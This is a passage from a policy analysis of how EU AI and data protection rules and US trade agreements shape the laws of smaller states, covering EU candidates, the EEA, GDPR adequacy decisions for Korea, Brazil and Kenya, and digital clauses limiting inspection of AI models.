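| Keeps the original date of 2 August 2026 | As soon as the law takes effect | Its firms carry the duties almost a year before firms in the EU |
| Keeps the original two-year waiting period | December 2028 | It starts a year after the EU |
| Copies the new date | 2 December 2027 | It starts with the EU, but must amend its law if the EU changes the date again |
| Ties the date to accession | When the country joins | Nobody has to comply before then |

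The earliest date would be hardest on small firms. The EU delayed its rules to allow time for technical standards, but a firm in Belgrade would have to comply without them. Serbia's regulator would be enforcing high-risk rules before any EU regulator did, so it would have no example to follow. A foreign supplier might keep its product out of Serbia for a year.

A candidate could instead write into its law that the duties begin when they begin in the EU. Krivokapić and Muftić call this method "referencing" and consider it rare and difficult, partly because national constitutions restrict it. Serbia's parliament would be letting EU institutions, in which Serbia has no vote, decide when a Serbian law takes effect.

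The amending law changed dates and also added a ninth ban, on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, which a draft based on the 2024 text would omit. Each further amendment makes more work for the drafters and gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to wait.

The external incentives model predicts that this kind of uncertainty slows adoption. Serbia left its end-of-year deadline unchanged in August, a month after the postponement, which is mild evidence against the prediction. But Serbia had EU money at stake, and it has not produced a law.

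### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already apply much of the EU's law, although they are not members or trying to satisfy a benchmark. They belong to the single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). When the EU adopts a law relevant to that market, a joint committee of the EU and the three countries decides whether to add it to the agreement. If it does, each country must make the law part of its national law. A regulation keeps its wording, so no country has to write its own version.

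Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already have access to the EU's single market, so the EU's leverage is the threat that they could lose part of it. If they refuse a law, the part of the European Economic Area agreement it affects can lapse. The EU has rarely come close to carrying out this threat. Norway's government announced in 2011 that it would reject an EU directive on postal services, but a new government dropped the objection two years later, before the EU had suspended anything.

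The GDPR began to apply in the EU in May 2018 and in the EEA countries that July. Norway's data protection authority has since used it against large companies. In 2021 it fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner, about €6.5 million at the time, for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. That is nearly 400 times the maximum fine in Serbia. In June 2025, Norway's government published a draft law for the AI Act and proposed that the existing communications regulator coordinate supervision, which would avoid creating a new agency.

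The EEA route seems to produce enforcement as well as law, but Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are rich and had strong administrations before they joined the EEA. Norway might have enforced its own privacy law just as firmly. Liechtenstein is the most relevant example for smaller states because it has only about 40,000 people. If it can supervise high-risk AI competently, a small population can't be the main obstacle in Montenegro.

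The agreement also gives the three countries a defined place in the EU's system before (or without) membership, which the Western Balkans lack. Krivokapić and Muftić propose separate agreements on digital rules between the EU and each Western Balkan country, modelled on planned agreements on mobile roaming. A country would gain access to parts of the EU's digital system after adopting the relevant law, and could lose that access if it stopped complying. This reward would arrive sooner than membership and be easier for the EU to withdraw. The EU would have to agree to grant partial access, though, and Serbia's five-year wait to open one cluster suggests that member states may not agree quickly.

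### What would settle the question

The best time to test this begins on 2 December 2027, when the EU's own high-risk duties start and candidates can no longer justify inaction by saying that the EU's rules don't yet apply. Researchers could then compare candidates on how many people work on AI supervision, who appoints and can dismiss the regulator's head, how many complaints the regulator has investigated, and whether it has ordered a ministry to change or switch off a system. An order against the regulator's own government would be much stronger evidence that the law works than another statute would be.

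Researchers would also need to see what happens when a country's prospects of membership change suddenly. Serbia's new government may get Cluster 3 opened, and North Macedonia may adopt its constitutional amendments. If work on AI supervision picks up soon afterwards in either country, but not in its neighbours, the prospect of membership is probably a real cause. Any progress in Georgia while its bid is frozen must have another explanation. Records of who asked for a particular clause, like those Kelley used for minority rights, could then show whether the Commission, a lender or a local campaign was responsible.

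Montenegro may eventually be the clearest test. If it joins in 2028 with a trained authority that starts handling cases within months, the years of preparation will have achieved what the regulation alone could not. But if the authority exists only on paper, the member states will have already granted full membership, and the Commission will have only court cases and fines to enforce the law.

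## Do data adequacy decisions change practice or only statutes?

A country that will not join the EU for years, or ever, can still benefit from changing its laws, because the European Commission can grant it an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow there freely from the EU. The Commission must examine both the text of the country's law and how the country applies it, so in principle a statute alone should not be enough.

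### How a country passes or fails

Article 45 of the GDPR lists what the Commission must examine. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) sorts the list into three groups. The first is the country's legal system, including the limits on government access to data and the remedies for individuals. The second is an effective independent authority, and the third is the country's international commitments.

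EU legislation had not defined "adequate" when Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that another country's protection need not be identical to the EU's but must be "essentially equivalent". Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025) explain in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* that the Court required the Commission to check both rules and practice. The Court also gave the Commission less discretion than usual because fundamental rights were at stake.

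The formal procedure starts when the Commission publishes a draft decision. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives an opinion that the Commission can ignore. Representatives of the member states then vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. The member states could block a decision but have never done so. Most of the bargaining happens earlier, in talks where the other government informally commits to bring its standards closer to the EU's.

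The Commission must review each decision at least every four years, and it can amend, suspend or repeal one if protection lapses. The Court can also annul a decision. It annulled the Safe Harbor decision in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both times over American surveillance. In the second case it found that American law put no clear limits on some surveillance programmes and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge them in court. Privacy Shield ended immediately. Firms could still use standard contracts, but they had to check for themselves whether the law of the destination country would undermine the contract.

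These judgments make the threat of losing adequacy unusually believable, because a court doesn't need to protect a trade relationship. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited signals intelligence and created a Data Protection Review Court, and the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The threat therefore changed policy even in the United States, though only through an order that a later president can revoke.

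### Who has a decision

In September 2026 the adequacy list covered 16 countries and territories, Rijo reports. Seven are in Europe: Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Andorra, the Faroe Islands and the British Crown dependencies of Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. The other nine are the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Uruguay, Israel, South Korea, Japan and New Zealand. The European Patent Organisation joined the list in July 2025 as the first international body, and Brazil followed in January 2026. Some decisions are partial. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, and the US decision covers only companies that certify they follow its principles.

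Five of the 16 jurisdictions with an adequacy decision are European territories or microstates with roughly 100,000 people or fewer. Most of the others are rich. The only developing countries with a decision are three in Latin America, and no African country has one.

Kenya may be the first. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that Kenya finished two years of technical talks with the Commission on 16 November 2026. It predicts the biggest gains for firms that handle European customers' data, such as call centres and other outsourcers. Each side still has to adopt its own decision, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*. Kenya passed its data protection law in 2019, so it will have borne the burden of that law for at least seven years before it benefits from an adequacy decision.

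The Commission's draft on Kenya will be a good test of how much practice counts. If the draft examines how far Kenya's data protection authority has closed its large resource gap and how it handles complaints, that would suggest the Commission takes enforcement seriously, whereas a mostly clause-by-clause comparison of the two laws would suggest that a good statute is enough.

### South Korea

South Korea already had a strict data protection law in 2011, but several agencies shared enforcement. In 2020 its parliament made the Personal Information Protection Commission an independent central agency and gave it most of the enforcement powers, partly to satisfy the EU, which was unlikely to find the old arrangement equivalent to its own. The European Commission adopted its adequacy decision in December 2021.

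Korea also agreed to binding rules that apply only to data from Europe. For example, a Korean company that receives such data has to tell the people concerned what it is doing with it and meet extra conditions before sending it to a third country. The company's Korean customers did not get these protections. The decision did not cover credit information held by firms that the financial regulator supervises.

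Korea has since gone further, with amendments to its law that the EDPB welcomed in November 2026. People now have a general right to withdraw consent, and they can refuse a decision made by an automated system, including an AI system, or ask for an explanation if it affects them significantly. The amendments also strengthened the regulator's powers to investigate and punish. In 2025 Korea recognised the EU's data protection in return.

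The European Commission recognised Korea's data protection as adequate before Korean law included a general right to refuse automated decisions, so the right can't have been a condition of recognition. Korea may have added it to make a good impression before its first review, but legislators more likely thought it was useful as AI spread. Korea's separate AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also brought no reward from the EU.

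Korea's regulator uses its powers. In 2022 it fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won ($72 million) for collecting data for advertising without proper consent. In February 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in Korea while it addressed the regulator's concerns. If the EU's condition helped bring about the 2020 reform, it contributed to both actions. But Korea is rich, and its agencies could enforce laws well before 2020, so it is an easy test of the view that conditions change practice.

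Japan extended a protection it had adopted for EU data to all personal data, although the EU had not required it to. Japanese law once gave people no right to see data that a company planned to delete within six months. To win its 2019 adequacy decision, Japan removed this exception for data from the EU. A 2020 amendment, which took effect in 2022, removed it for all data.

### Brazil

Brazil's justice ministry opened its first public consultation on a data protection law in 2010, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the GDPR. By the time Brazil's Congress passed the General Data Protection Law in July 2018, the text closely followed the GDPR. The EU's model shaped the law, but the prospect of adequacy can't explain why Brazil started working on it.

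The prospect of an adequacy decision may explain more about Brazil's data protection authority, which began inside the president's office and became a separate body only in 2022. Article 45 of the GDPR makes the regulator's independence one of the elements in an adequacy assessment, so this change removed an obvious obstacle. Brazilian campaigners had also wanted an independent authority from the start. Brazil had less need than Japan or Korea for rules covering only European data, because its law already gave Brazilians most of the rights in the GDPR.

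The Commission then published its draft decision on 5 September 2025, received a 145-page opinion from the EDPB two months later, and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the EDPB had stressed how closely Brazil's system matched the GDPR. Brazil recognised the EU at almost the same time. *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (Duball) describes the decision as part of a broader trade partnership between the EU and Latin American countries.

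Brazil's data protection authority started enforcing slowly. In 2023 it issued its first fine, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), to a small telemarketing firm. But in July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of delay. It lifted the order after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

Brazil's order to Meta is one of the clearest cases of an imported data rule changing what an AI developer did in a country that hosts no frontier developer. It came 18 months before the adequacy decision. Meta had paused a similar plan in Europe a few weeks earlier at the Irish regulator's request, so the Brazilian officials may have been learning from their European colleagues as much as trying to impress the European Commission.

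### What a count of laws can and can't tell

Legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with a data privacy law in 2025, up from 162 in 2023. About 140 of them are outside the EU and its three EEA partners, and very few of those have an adequacy decision. He included any law that meets a basic international standard, so not all of these laws closely resemble the GDPR.

The total also combines countries whose governments passed laws for different reasons. Some wanted to win adequacy, and others simply admired the GDPR. Greenleaf points to another route, in which a government adopts EU standards through an international agreement, such as a Council of Europe convention.

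The details of each law are better evidence. A rule that covers only European data, such as Korea's extra duties for companies that receive it, almost certainly exists because of the condition, since a government that wanted the rule for its own reasons would have applied it to its own citizens' data too. A rule that goes beyond what the Commission required, or arrives after the decision, probably has another cause. By this test, adequacy directly produced fairly narrow changes in Japan and Korea, plus a stronger regulator in Korea. Most of what the three countries did for their own people had at least some domestic support.

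This test can miss effects of conditionality. A government may adopt a rule only to satisfy the EU, then apply it to everyone because running two systems is expensive. The negotiating record could settle such cases, but the Commission publishes little of it.

### What a decision is worth

The estimate Bhatti cites, of up to 14 percent more digital trade, is the top of a range that starts at 6 percent. It comes from a 2023 study by Ferracane and a different group of co-authors. They used a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how a policy affects trade. The model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the barriers between them, such as distance. The researchers then looked for extra trade in data-heavy services once an adequacy decision was in place.

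If a country sells the EU €200 million of digital services a year, an adequacy decision would add €12 million to €28 million in annual sales. That is useful, but only part of it is profit, and the country has to fund its regulator from a much broader budget. Without a decision, firms can still trade under standard contracts, so a decision mostly reduces paperwork and reassures nervous customers.

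The estimate is based on a small and unusual group of territories with adequacy decisions. Several are tiny, and some are financial centres whose trade is very different from Kenya's. In a 2017 policy paper, the Commission also listed commercial ties and the volume of data flows among its criteria for choosing which countries to assess. Some of the extra trade might therefore have happened without a decision, and the gain for a poor country could be well below 6 percent.

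### Is the test the same for everyone?

*EU adequacy assessments*, a 2025 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, compares successful and unsuccessful attempts to obtain adequacy decisions under the GDPR and the earlier directive. It finds that the Commission used to take trade into account and adopted some decisions that fell short of the EU's own standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

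Considering trade when choosing which countries to assess is fairly harmless, because the Commission has limited staff and can't assess every country at once. Letting trade affect whether a country passes is more serious, because it gives important trading partners a reason to expect a lower standard.

Lynskey and colleagues read every decision and the accompanying expert opinions, and found that the authorities' role had shrunk. Before the GDPR, their joint working group dealt directly with the other country. For instance, it sent Israel a list of issues needing reform and asked for more detail when Israel replied. Now the Commission collects the information and usually asks for the authorities' opinion after committing itself politically. It announced an agreement in principle with the United States in March 2022, and the EDPB didn't give its opinion until February 2023.

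The Commission's reviews of existing decisions are weaker still. It finished reviewing the eleven decisions made under the old directive only in January 2024, more than five and a half years after the GDPR took effect. It did not formally consult the EDPB, and it found all eleven countries adequate. Lynskey and colleagues doubt several of those findings and have similar doubts about the UK's adequacy.

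| Country | Weakness | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | No specific protection for sensitive data and few limits on sending data to other countries, both of which the authorities had raised in 2001 | Still adequate in 2024 |
| New Zealand | A similar gap for sensitive data | Still adequate in 2024 |
| Israel | Some reforms not yet in statute | Still adequate in 2024 |
| United Kingdom | A 2025 law lets firms use data for some security purposes without weighing the individual's interests | The Commission renewed its decisions in December 2025 |

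The EDPB's chair also complained that the Commission had not consistently checked whether the eleven countries had safeguards equivalent to the EU's for automated decisions. So a country can apparently keep its adequacy decision while doing little about these safeguards, which are the part of data protection law closest to AI rules.

The current dispute is about the United States again. The EU's adequacy decision for the US depends heavily on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' privacy promises. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Max Schrems's campaign group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's group wants the EU to withdraw the decision in an orderly way, and in July the European Data Protection Board asked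 the European Commission to review it.

The Commission replies that the framework still works. Louisa Klingvall, the official in charge of data flows, acknowledged "worrying signals" but said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not access by US intelligence agencies, and left the other legal tools for transfers intact. She added that the Commission was still assessing the situation (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a French member of parliament's challenge to the framework (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), but his appeal is pending and the court ruled before the change at the FTC.

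A more general defence is that equivalence doesn't require identical rules, so Canada could protect sensitive data through its regulator's guidance instead of a special clause. This is reasonable, and a stricter reading might push small countries into copying the GDPR word for word. The defence is less convincing when the same weakness has been on record for more than twenty years, or when a country lacks an independent regulator, which the EU treaties themselves require.

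Uneven treatment also weakens the incentive to reform. Suppose an important trading partner thinks it has a 90 percent chance of an adequacy decision if it reforms and a 70 percent chance if it doesn't. A poor country with little trade puts its chances at 20 percent with reform and zero without. Reform adds only 20 percentage points in both cases, because the first country expects to get the decision anyway and the second expects to be left out even if it reforms. Kenya's deal, if the Commission adopts it, should change the second country's estimate more than another favourable review of Canada would.

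### Could AI have an adequacy decision?

The AI Act has no adequacy decision. Its nearest equivalent is Article 39, which concerns conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check whether a product meets its legal requirements. If the EU has an agreement with another country, it can authorise that country's bodies to do the same work as the EU's own. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, those bodies must "meet the requirements" or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

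Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could check a medical device containing AI and approve it for sale in Europe, but it would apply the EU's rules, whatever Korean law required. The EU would be recognising the laboratory and would not need to judge Korea's AI law. A country that wanted this benefit would therefore want to build a good laboratory but would have hardly any reason to improve its law.

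Article 39 is also narrow. It is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and the Act defines conformity assessment as checking that a high-risk AI system meets that chapter's requirements. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, can do this check themselves instead of using an outside body. General-purpose models fall under a different chapter, so a foreign laboratory can't use Article 39 to certify that a frontier model is safe.

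The EU would have to write new law to make adequacy decisions about model safety. The Commission could then accept another government's supervision of a developer in place of some of its own. Article 45 of the GDPR provides a rough template, but each part would be harder to measure for model safety than for data protection.

| What the Commission examines for data | What it would have to examine for frontier models | Main difficulty |
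| --- | --- | --- |
| The data protection law | Whether developers must test for severe risks and act on the results before release | Tests and compute thresholds go out of date quickly |
| An independent authority | Whether the regulator can test a model itself and stop its release | Few people have the skills |
| Government access to data | Whether the government exempts its own military models or blocks the sharing of test results | Much of this is secret |
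| Remedies for individuals | Whether people abroad can get a dangerous model fixed or withdrawn | One failure could harm people in many countries at once |
| Enforcement in practice | What the regulator did after a bad test result or a serious incident | There is very little record so far |

California would be a difficult first case, because SB 53 sets no standard that a model has to meet before release. The law would probably fail a strict test of equivalence with the EU's Code of Practice, but it might pass a lenient one of the kind the Commission has applied to some data protection laws. A review every four years would be far too slow, since several generations of models could be released and replaced between reviews.

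The comparison fails for a smaller state in two ways. The state could pass an excellent law but have no developer to apply it to, so the Commission could judge only the statute. The reward would also be worth almost nothing to the state, because it has no frontier models to sell in Europe.

The EU could instead offer smaller states access to the safety reports that developers send to the AI Office. It would need to know that a state's regulator could keep the reports secret and had staff who could understand them. The Commission can check both before it shares anything, and it can stop sharing if the regulator leaks a report or loses its experts. Unlike a full adequacy test for model safety, this check would examine work that a small state's regulator would be doing.

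## Whose rules do trade agreements carry?

A country that wants an adequacy decision usually has to make its data protection law stricter. In a trade agreement, the side with the larger market can also ask its partner to repeal a rule, or to promise never to pass one. The United States has done this in ten agreements on reciprocal trade since October 2025, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. None of these partners hosts a frontier AI developer.

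The agreements grew out of the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Partners that negotiated got lower rates. Malaysia's fell from 24 to 19 percent (Yusof, *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, 2026) and Indonesia's from 32 to 19 percent (Winarto, *FACTBOX-Status of Asian Nations' Trade Talks with Trump*, 2026). In return, the partners promised to change a long list of laws. Some of these changes make rules stricter. For example, Malaysia must ban imports made with forced labour. The digital clauses mostly remove rules or prevent new ones. One commits Malaysia to stop requiring American social media platforms and cloud providers to pay 6 percent of their local revenue into a domestic fund.

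*Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), quotes the digital clauses of all ten agreements side by side. CCIA represents technology companies and favours most of these clauses. Its quotations from the main text of the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) match the treaty, except that CCIA runs two footnotes together.

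CCIA's summaries need to be read more carefully than its quotations. CCIA calls all ten agreements binding, but each takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures and notify each other, which has not happened for some of the agreements.

### Equal treatment for American services

In all ten agreements, the partner promises not to discriminate against American digital products, and in all but Bangladesh's the promise also covers digital services. A government that made this promise could not require a licence for American chatbots while exempting local ones. It could still require every chatbot to tell users that it is a machine, or ban every company from offering tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

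A frontier AI safety duty is harder to classify. Suppose Guatemala copied the EU's threshold and required safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The law wouldn't mention nationality, but Guatemala has no such developers, so every company covered would be foreign and many would be American. The ten agreements ban digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". Their clauses on digital services omit that phrase, so Guatemala could argue that these clauses cover only rules that single out American companies. The US government could answer that a rule which falls mainly on American companies discriminates against them, whatever its wording. Guatemala would have a better case if the duty also covered Chinese developers than if it set a revenue threshold that only American companies met.

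Ecuador made a broader promise about services. It agreed to refrain from "new barriers that restrict U.S. services suppliers", regardless of how it treats other suppliers, so a safety test that every developer had to pass might still count as a barrier. CCIA's summary groups Ecuador with countries that promised only equal treatment, which understates what Ecuador promised.

A footnote in Malaysia's deal preserves its "right to regulate in the public interest". The American consumer group Public Citizen calls this footnote "paltry" in *Trump's Secret Trade Deals with Malaysia and Cambodia Revealed* and points out that Cambodia did not get one. It counts 48 cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in which governments relied on a similar exception, and says that they lost 46. Those cases involved different wording and an independent panel of judges, so the figure is only a rough guide to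 how the footnote would work.

Indonesia also agreed not to require American platforms to support domestic news organisations through paid licences or profit-sharing. Governments elsewhere are considering whether AI companies should pay for the journalism their chatbots use. The clause does not specify whether a chatbot counts as a "platform service". If it does, Indonesia has given up the option of requiring such payments from American companies.

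### Inspecting an American model before sale

Suppose Malaysia's agreement is in force and the country's parliament bans the sale of any frontier model until a government laboratory has inspected it. An American developer applies for permission, and the laboratory asks for the model's source code.

Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from requiring an American company, as a condition for doing business there, to hand over or give access to its source code, a production process, "a particular technology" or "other proprietary knowledge". The other nine agreements contain much the same ban.

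An exception in the article lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. If somebody used the model to attack a Malaysian hospital's computers, the regulator could demand the code as part of its investigation.

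The safer reading of the exception is that Malaysia can inspect a particular model when it has a particular reason, but can't require every company to submit its code before selling. Malaysia might argue that its laboratory also carries out a "specific inspection", since it examines one named model at a time and the exception doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. That is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would let a government get round the ban by calling every routine demand for code an inspection, and the United States would probably object.

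The laboratory may want a model's weights more than its code. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and a model's behaviour depends largely on them. Reading the program that runs the model reveals little about what it will do. The ban probably covers weights, as "proprietary knowledge" or "a particular technology", but the exception mentions only source code and algorithms. On a literal reading, Malaysia has given up the right to demand the weights before sale and has not clearly kept the right to demand them after an accident.

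| What the laboratory asks for | Likely result under Article 3.4 |
| --- | --- |
| Source code of every model before sale | Barred |
| Weights before sale | Probably barred |
| The developer's unpublished safety tests before sale | Uncertain, since they may be "proprietary knowledge" |
| Answers to its own test questions through the public service | Allowed, because the laboratory gets only what any customer gets |
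| Source code of one model after an incident | Allowed, if the regulator protects it |
| Weights of one model after an incident | Uncertain |
| Access to a model that helps run the power grid | Allowed as far as the grid's safe operation requires |
| Access as a term of a ministry's own contract | Allowed, because the article exempts government purchasing |

The unpublished safety tests matter most for a smaller state. Malaysia might break the agreement if it required developers to submit a report before sale, like the one they send the EU's AI Office, even though this would hardly delay them. Malaysia could reduce the risk by asking for a summary without trade secrets or by accepting the report already written for the EU, but the developer could still refuse.

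Without special access, the laboratory could buy an ordinary subscription, ask dangerous questions in Malay and Tamil, and publish the results. It couldn't test a version of a model that had no safety training, which evaluators use to find out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. It also couldn't test a model before the developer offered it to anyone.

Malaysia negotiated more exceptions than most partners, including ones for critical infrastructure and financial supervision. Jordan's agreement omits even the exemption for government purchasing that most of the others have. In every case the ban protects only Americans, so Malaysia could demand the code of a Chinese model before sale but would have to wait for an incident to demand the code of an American one.

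### Tests, personal data and other treaties

The clauses on goods bring in American testing rules. Malaysia must admit American goods that comply with applicable US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". Suppose an American hospital scanner uses AI to mark possible tumours and has passed the checks that apply in the United States. Malaysia could not insist on a second test, even if its doctors suspected that the system worked less well on Malaysian patients. If no American standard covered the AI in the scanner, Malaysia might argue that it had nothing to accept, but the agreement doesn't settle this.

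Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a foreign laboratory do the checking but requires it to apply the EU's rules, whereas Malaysia would be accepting American rules along with American laboratories. CCIA considers clauses like Malaysia's "particularly relevant" to AI-enabled technologies, because repeated testing can delay a product or keep it out of a market. These clauses would block much of an EU-style law on AI inside imported American products, but they would not affect a law on hiring software or chatbots, which companies supply as services.

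Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection under Indonesian law. The European Commission is supposed to examine a country before recognising its data protection as adequate, whereas Indonesia promised recognition in exchange for a lower tariff. Argentina, El Salvador and Guatemala made similar promises, and Ecuador agreed to try to do so by the end of 2026.

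An American AI developer could then move Indonesians' personal data to its data centres in the United States without further safeguards for the transfer. Indonesia could still decide whether the developer may use the data for training. It could issue an order like the one Brazil gave Meta, because Brazil objected to Meta's planned use of people's posts, not to where Meta stored them.

Argentina's promise to recognise the whole of the United States could cause trouble with the EU, which has recognised Argentina's own data protection as adequate. The EU's decision on the United States covers only companies that certify they follow its principles. A European customer's data could therefore reach Argentina and then go to an American company that the EU's decision doesn't cover. The Commission would examine this in a strict review of Argentina's adequacy, although its past reviews have rarely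 been strict.

Malaysia must also consult the United States before it enters a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Public Citizen says that the United States gets the final say over such agreements, which goes further than the article does. A separate article, though, lets the United States terminate the whole agreement and bring back the old tariff if Malaysia signs a free trade or preferential economic agreement that threatens those interests and talks fail. Jordan's agreement allows termination over a digital trade agreement specifically. The main text of Malaysia's agreement doesn't define "essential U.S. interests". If Malaysia wanted better access to the EU in return for adopting AI rules that Washington disliked, it would have to guess whether the United States would object. (The same agreement commits Malaysia to align with American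 export controls.)

### The case for the clauses and the case against

CCIA argues that governments often use digital rules to favour local companies. In its view, demands for source code can expose a company's most valuable assets to competitors, and requirements to store data locally often serve to keep foreign companies out. It also objects that special obligations for large platforms penalise successful American companies without clear evidence of harm to consumers. CCIA says the partner country benefits from the trade rules too, because its businesses and hospitals get better products sooner. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, makes a similar argument for US tariffs, though not for these clauses, saying the tariffs will create "a level playing field for American workers".

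A better argument for the source code clause is that a small regulator would be a tempting target for thieves. If ten countries each held a copy of a frontier model's weights, an attacker would need to break into only the least secure one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect their models against theft, and a pre-sale rule that spread copies across many countries would undermine that protection.

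Some of the clauses also protect people from their own governments. Bangladesh must amend or repeal a 2021 regulation so that messaging services no longer have to trace encrypted messages or give the authorities their encryption keys. This change, which American trade negotiators insisted on, may well make Bangladeshi journalists safer.

Public Citizen objects that the US government negotiated in secret and got partners to change their laws while promising almost nothing itself. The agreement with Malaysia supports the charge of one-sidedness. Four of the five articles in its digital section bind only Malaysia, and the fifth, a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, binds both countries. Bangladesh also agreed to give due consideration to feedback from the US government and American companies when it writes its data protection law. This gives a foreign government a formal say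 in a smaller state's rules, in addition to the problem Okolo and Raji complain of, that smaller states have no say in the rules of other countries.

Some of Public Citizen's other claims go too far. It says Malaysia and Cambodia may not tax digital service providers, but the agreements forbid only taxes that discriminate against American companies. It also says the two countries may not regulate data exports, although Malaysia's clause allows "appropriate protections". And it warns that a ban on source code reviews would let companies hide misconduct, as Volkswagen did with software that cheated on emissions tests. But researchers first exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and a suspicious regulator could then use the ban's exception for investigations.

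That defence is weaker for a frontier model. A regulator can recall a car after finding a fault, but a model that helps someone build a weapon could do irreversible harm before anyone opens an investigation. The agreements allow inspection mainly after the fact, which suits ordinary consumer products better than the dangers that frontier AI safety duties address.

### Enforcement by tariff

The agreements have no independent tribunal. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken a promise, it should consult Malaysia "when practicable" and may then act under American law. A separate paragraph lets each side raise tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, to protect its economy or security, or for "other similar reasons". Malaysia could therefore face a higher tariff even if it kept every promise.

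If consultations under Bangladesh's agreement fail, the United States may bring back the tariff rate in Executive Order 14257, the April 2025 order that announced the reciprocal tariffs. Malaysia's agreement sets a return to that order's tariffs as the penalty for signing a harmful agreement with another country.

Public Citizen concludes that the deals lack enforcement mechanisms, so it is unclear how much the promises mean. The deals do lack formal enforcement, but a government that sells a large share of its exports to the United States has good reason to keep its promises anyway. However, Washington also needs that government to believe that compliance will protect it, and the agreements give it little reason to believe this.

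The Supreme Court then removed the legal basis of the original threat on 20 February 2026, when it ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the reciprocal tariffs, did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Wester and Snedden, trade specialists at the Asia Society Policy Institute, write that within hours Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on imports from all countries under a different law, which allowed it to last for 150 days. The administration said it would use that time to prepare more durable tariffs.

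The ruling left the agreements in an odd legal position. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog post *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* explains that the administration had tried to separate its power to make the deals from its power to impose the tariffs. The president ended the tariffs but kept the emergency declaration, and could argue that the deals continue as long as the emergency does. The post questions whether this argument gives the deals a proper basis in statute. It also notes that the reciprocal tariff on which Taiwan's agreement relies no longer exists.

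The penalties that name the April 2025 order have the same problem, because the president can no longer charge those rates under the emergency law. The general right to raise tariffs for other reasons remains, provided another law authorises the increase.

The administration has since turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices after an investigation and consultations. In July it imposed tariffs of 10 percent on Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia and 12.5 percent on Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines, citing forced labour. Yusof reports that Malaysia's lower rate depends on whether it carries out the reforms it promised.

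On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade deals, announced a second finding, that 14 economies had harmed American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The proposed tariffs stay within the levels set in trade deals and would come only after a hearing on 25 January, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026). These tariffs may not last. Federal courts had already cut the tariff programme down twice in 2026, as Almazora notes in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026).

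The change is somewhat reassuring for a government considering an AI law. The president could announce an emergency tariff overnight, but Section 301 requires an investigation first, which would give the government warning and a chance to respond. The tariffs so far target forced labour and factory capacity, not digital rules. Wester and Snedden thought digital taxes might come next, and an investigation into an AI law would follow the same procedure.

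### Did the promises outlast the tariffs?

Five of the ten partners are on the November list, and they faced the sharpest change in what a deal was worth.

| Partner | Signed | Position since the ruling | Tariff proposed in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia | 26 October 2025 | Said in February it would not make "any hasty decisions"; in November it cited the pact to argue for a total of no more than 19% | 18% |
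| Cambodia | October 2025 | Said in February it would go ahead with ratification | 18%, or up to 25% if talks go badly |
| Bangladesh | 9 February 2026 | Neither side has ratified | 18%, or up to 20% |
| Taiwan | 12 February 2026 | Confident that its terms will not change | 15% |
| Indonesia | 19 February 2026 | Neither side has ratified; expects the rate in its deal | 18% |

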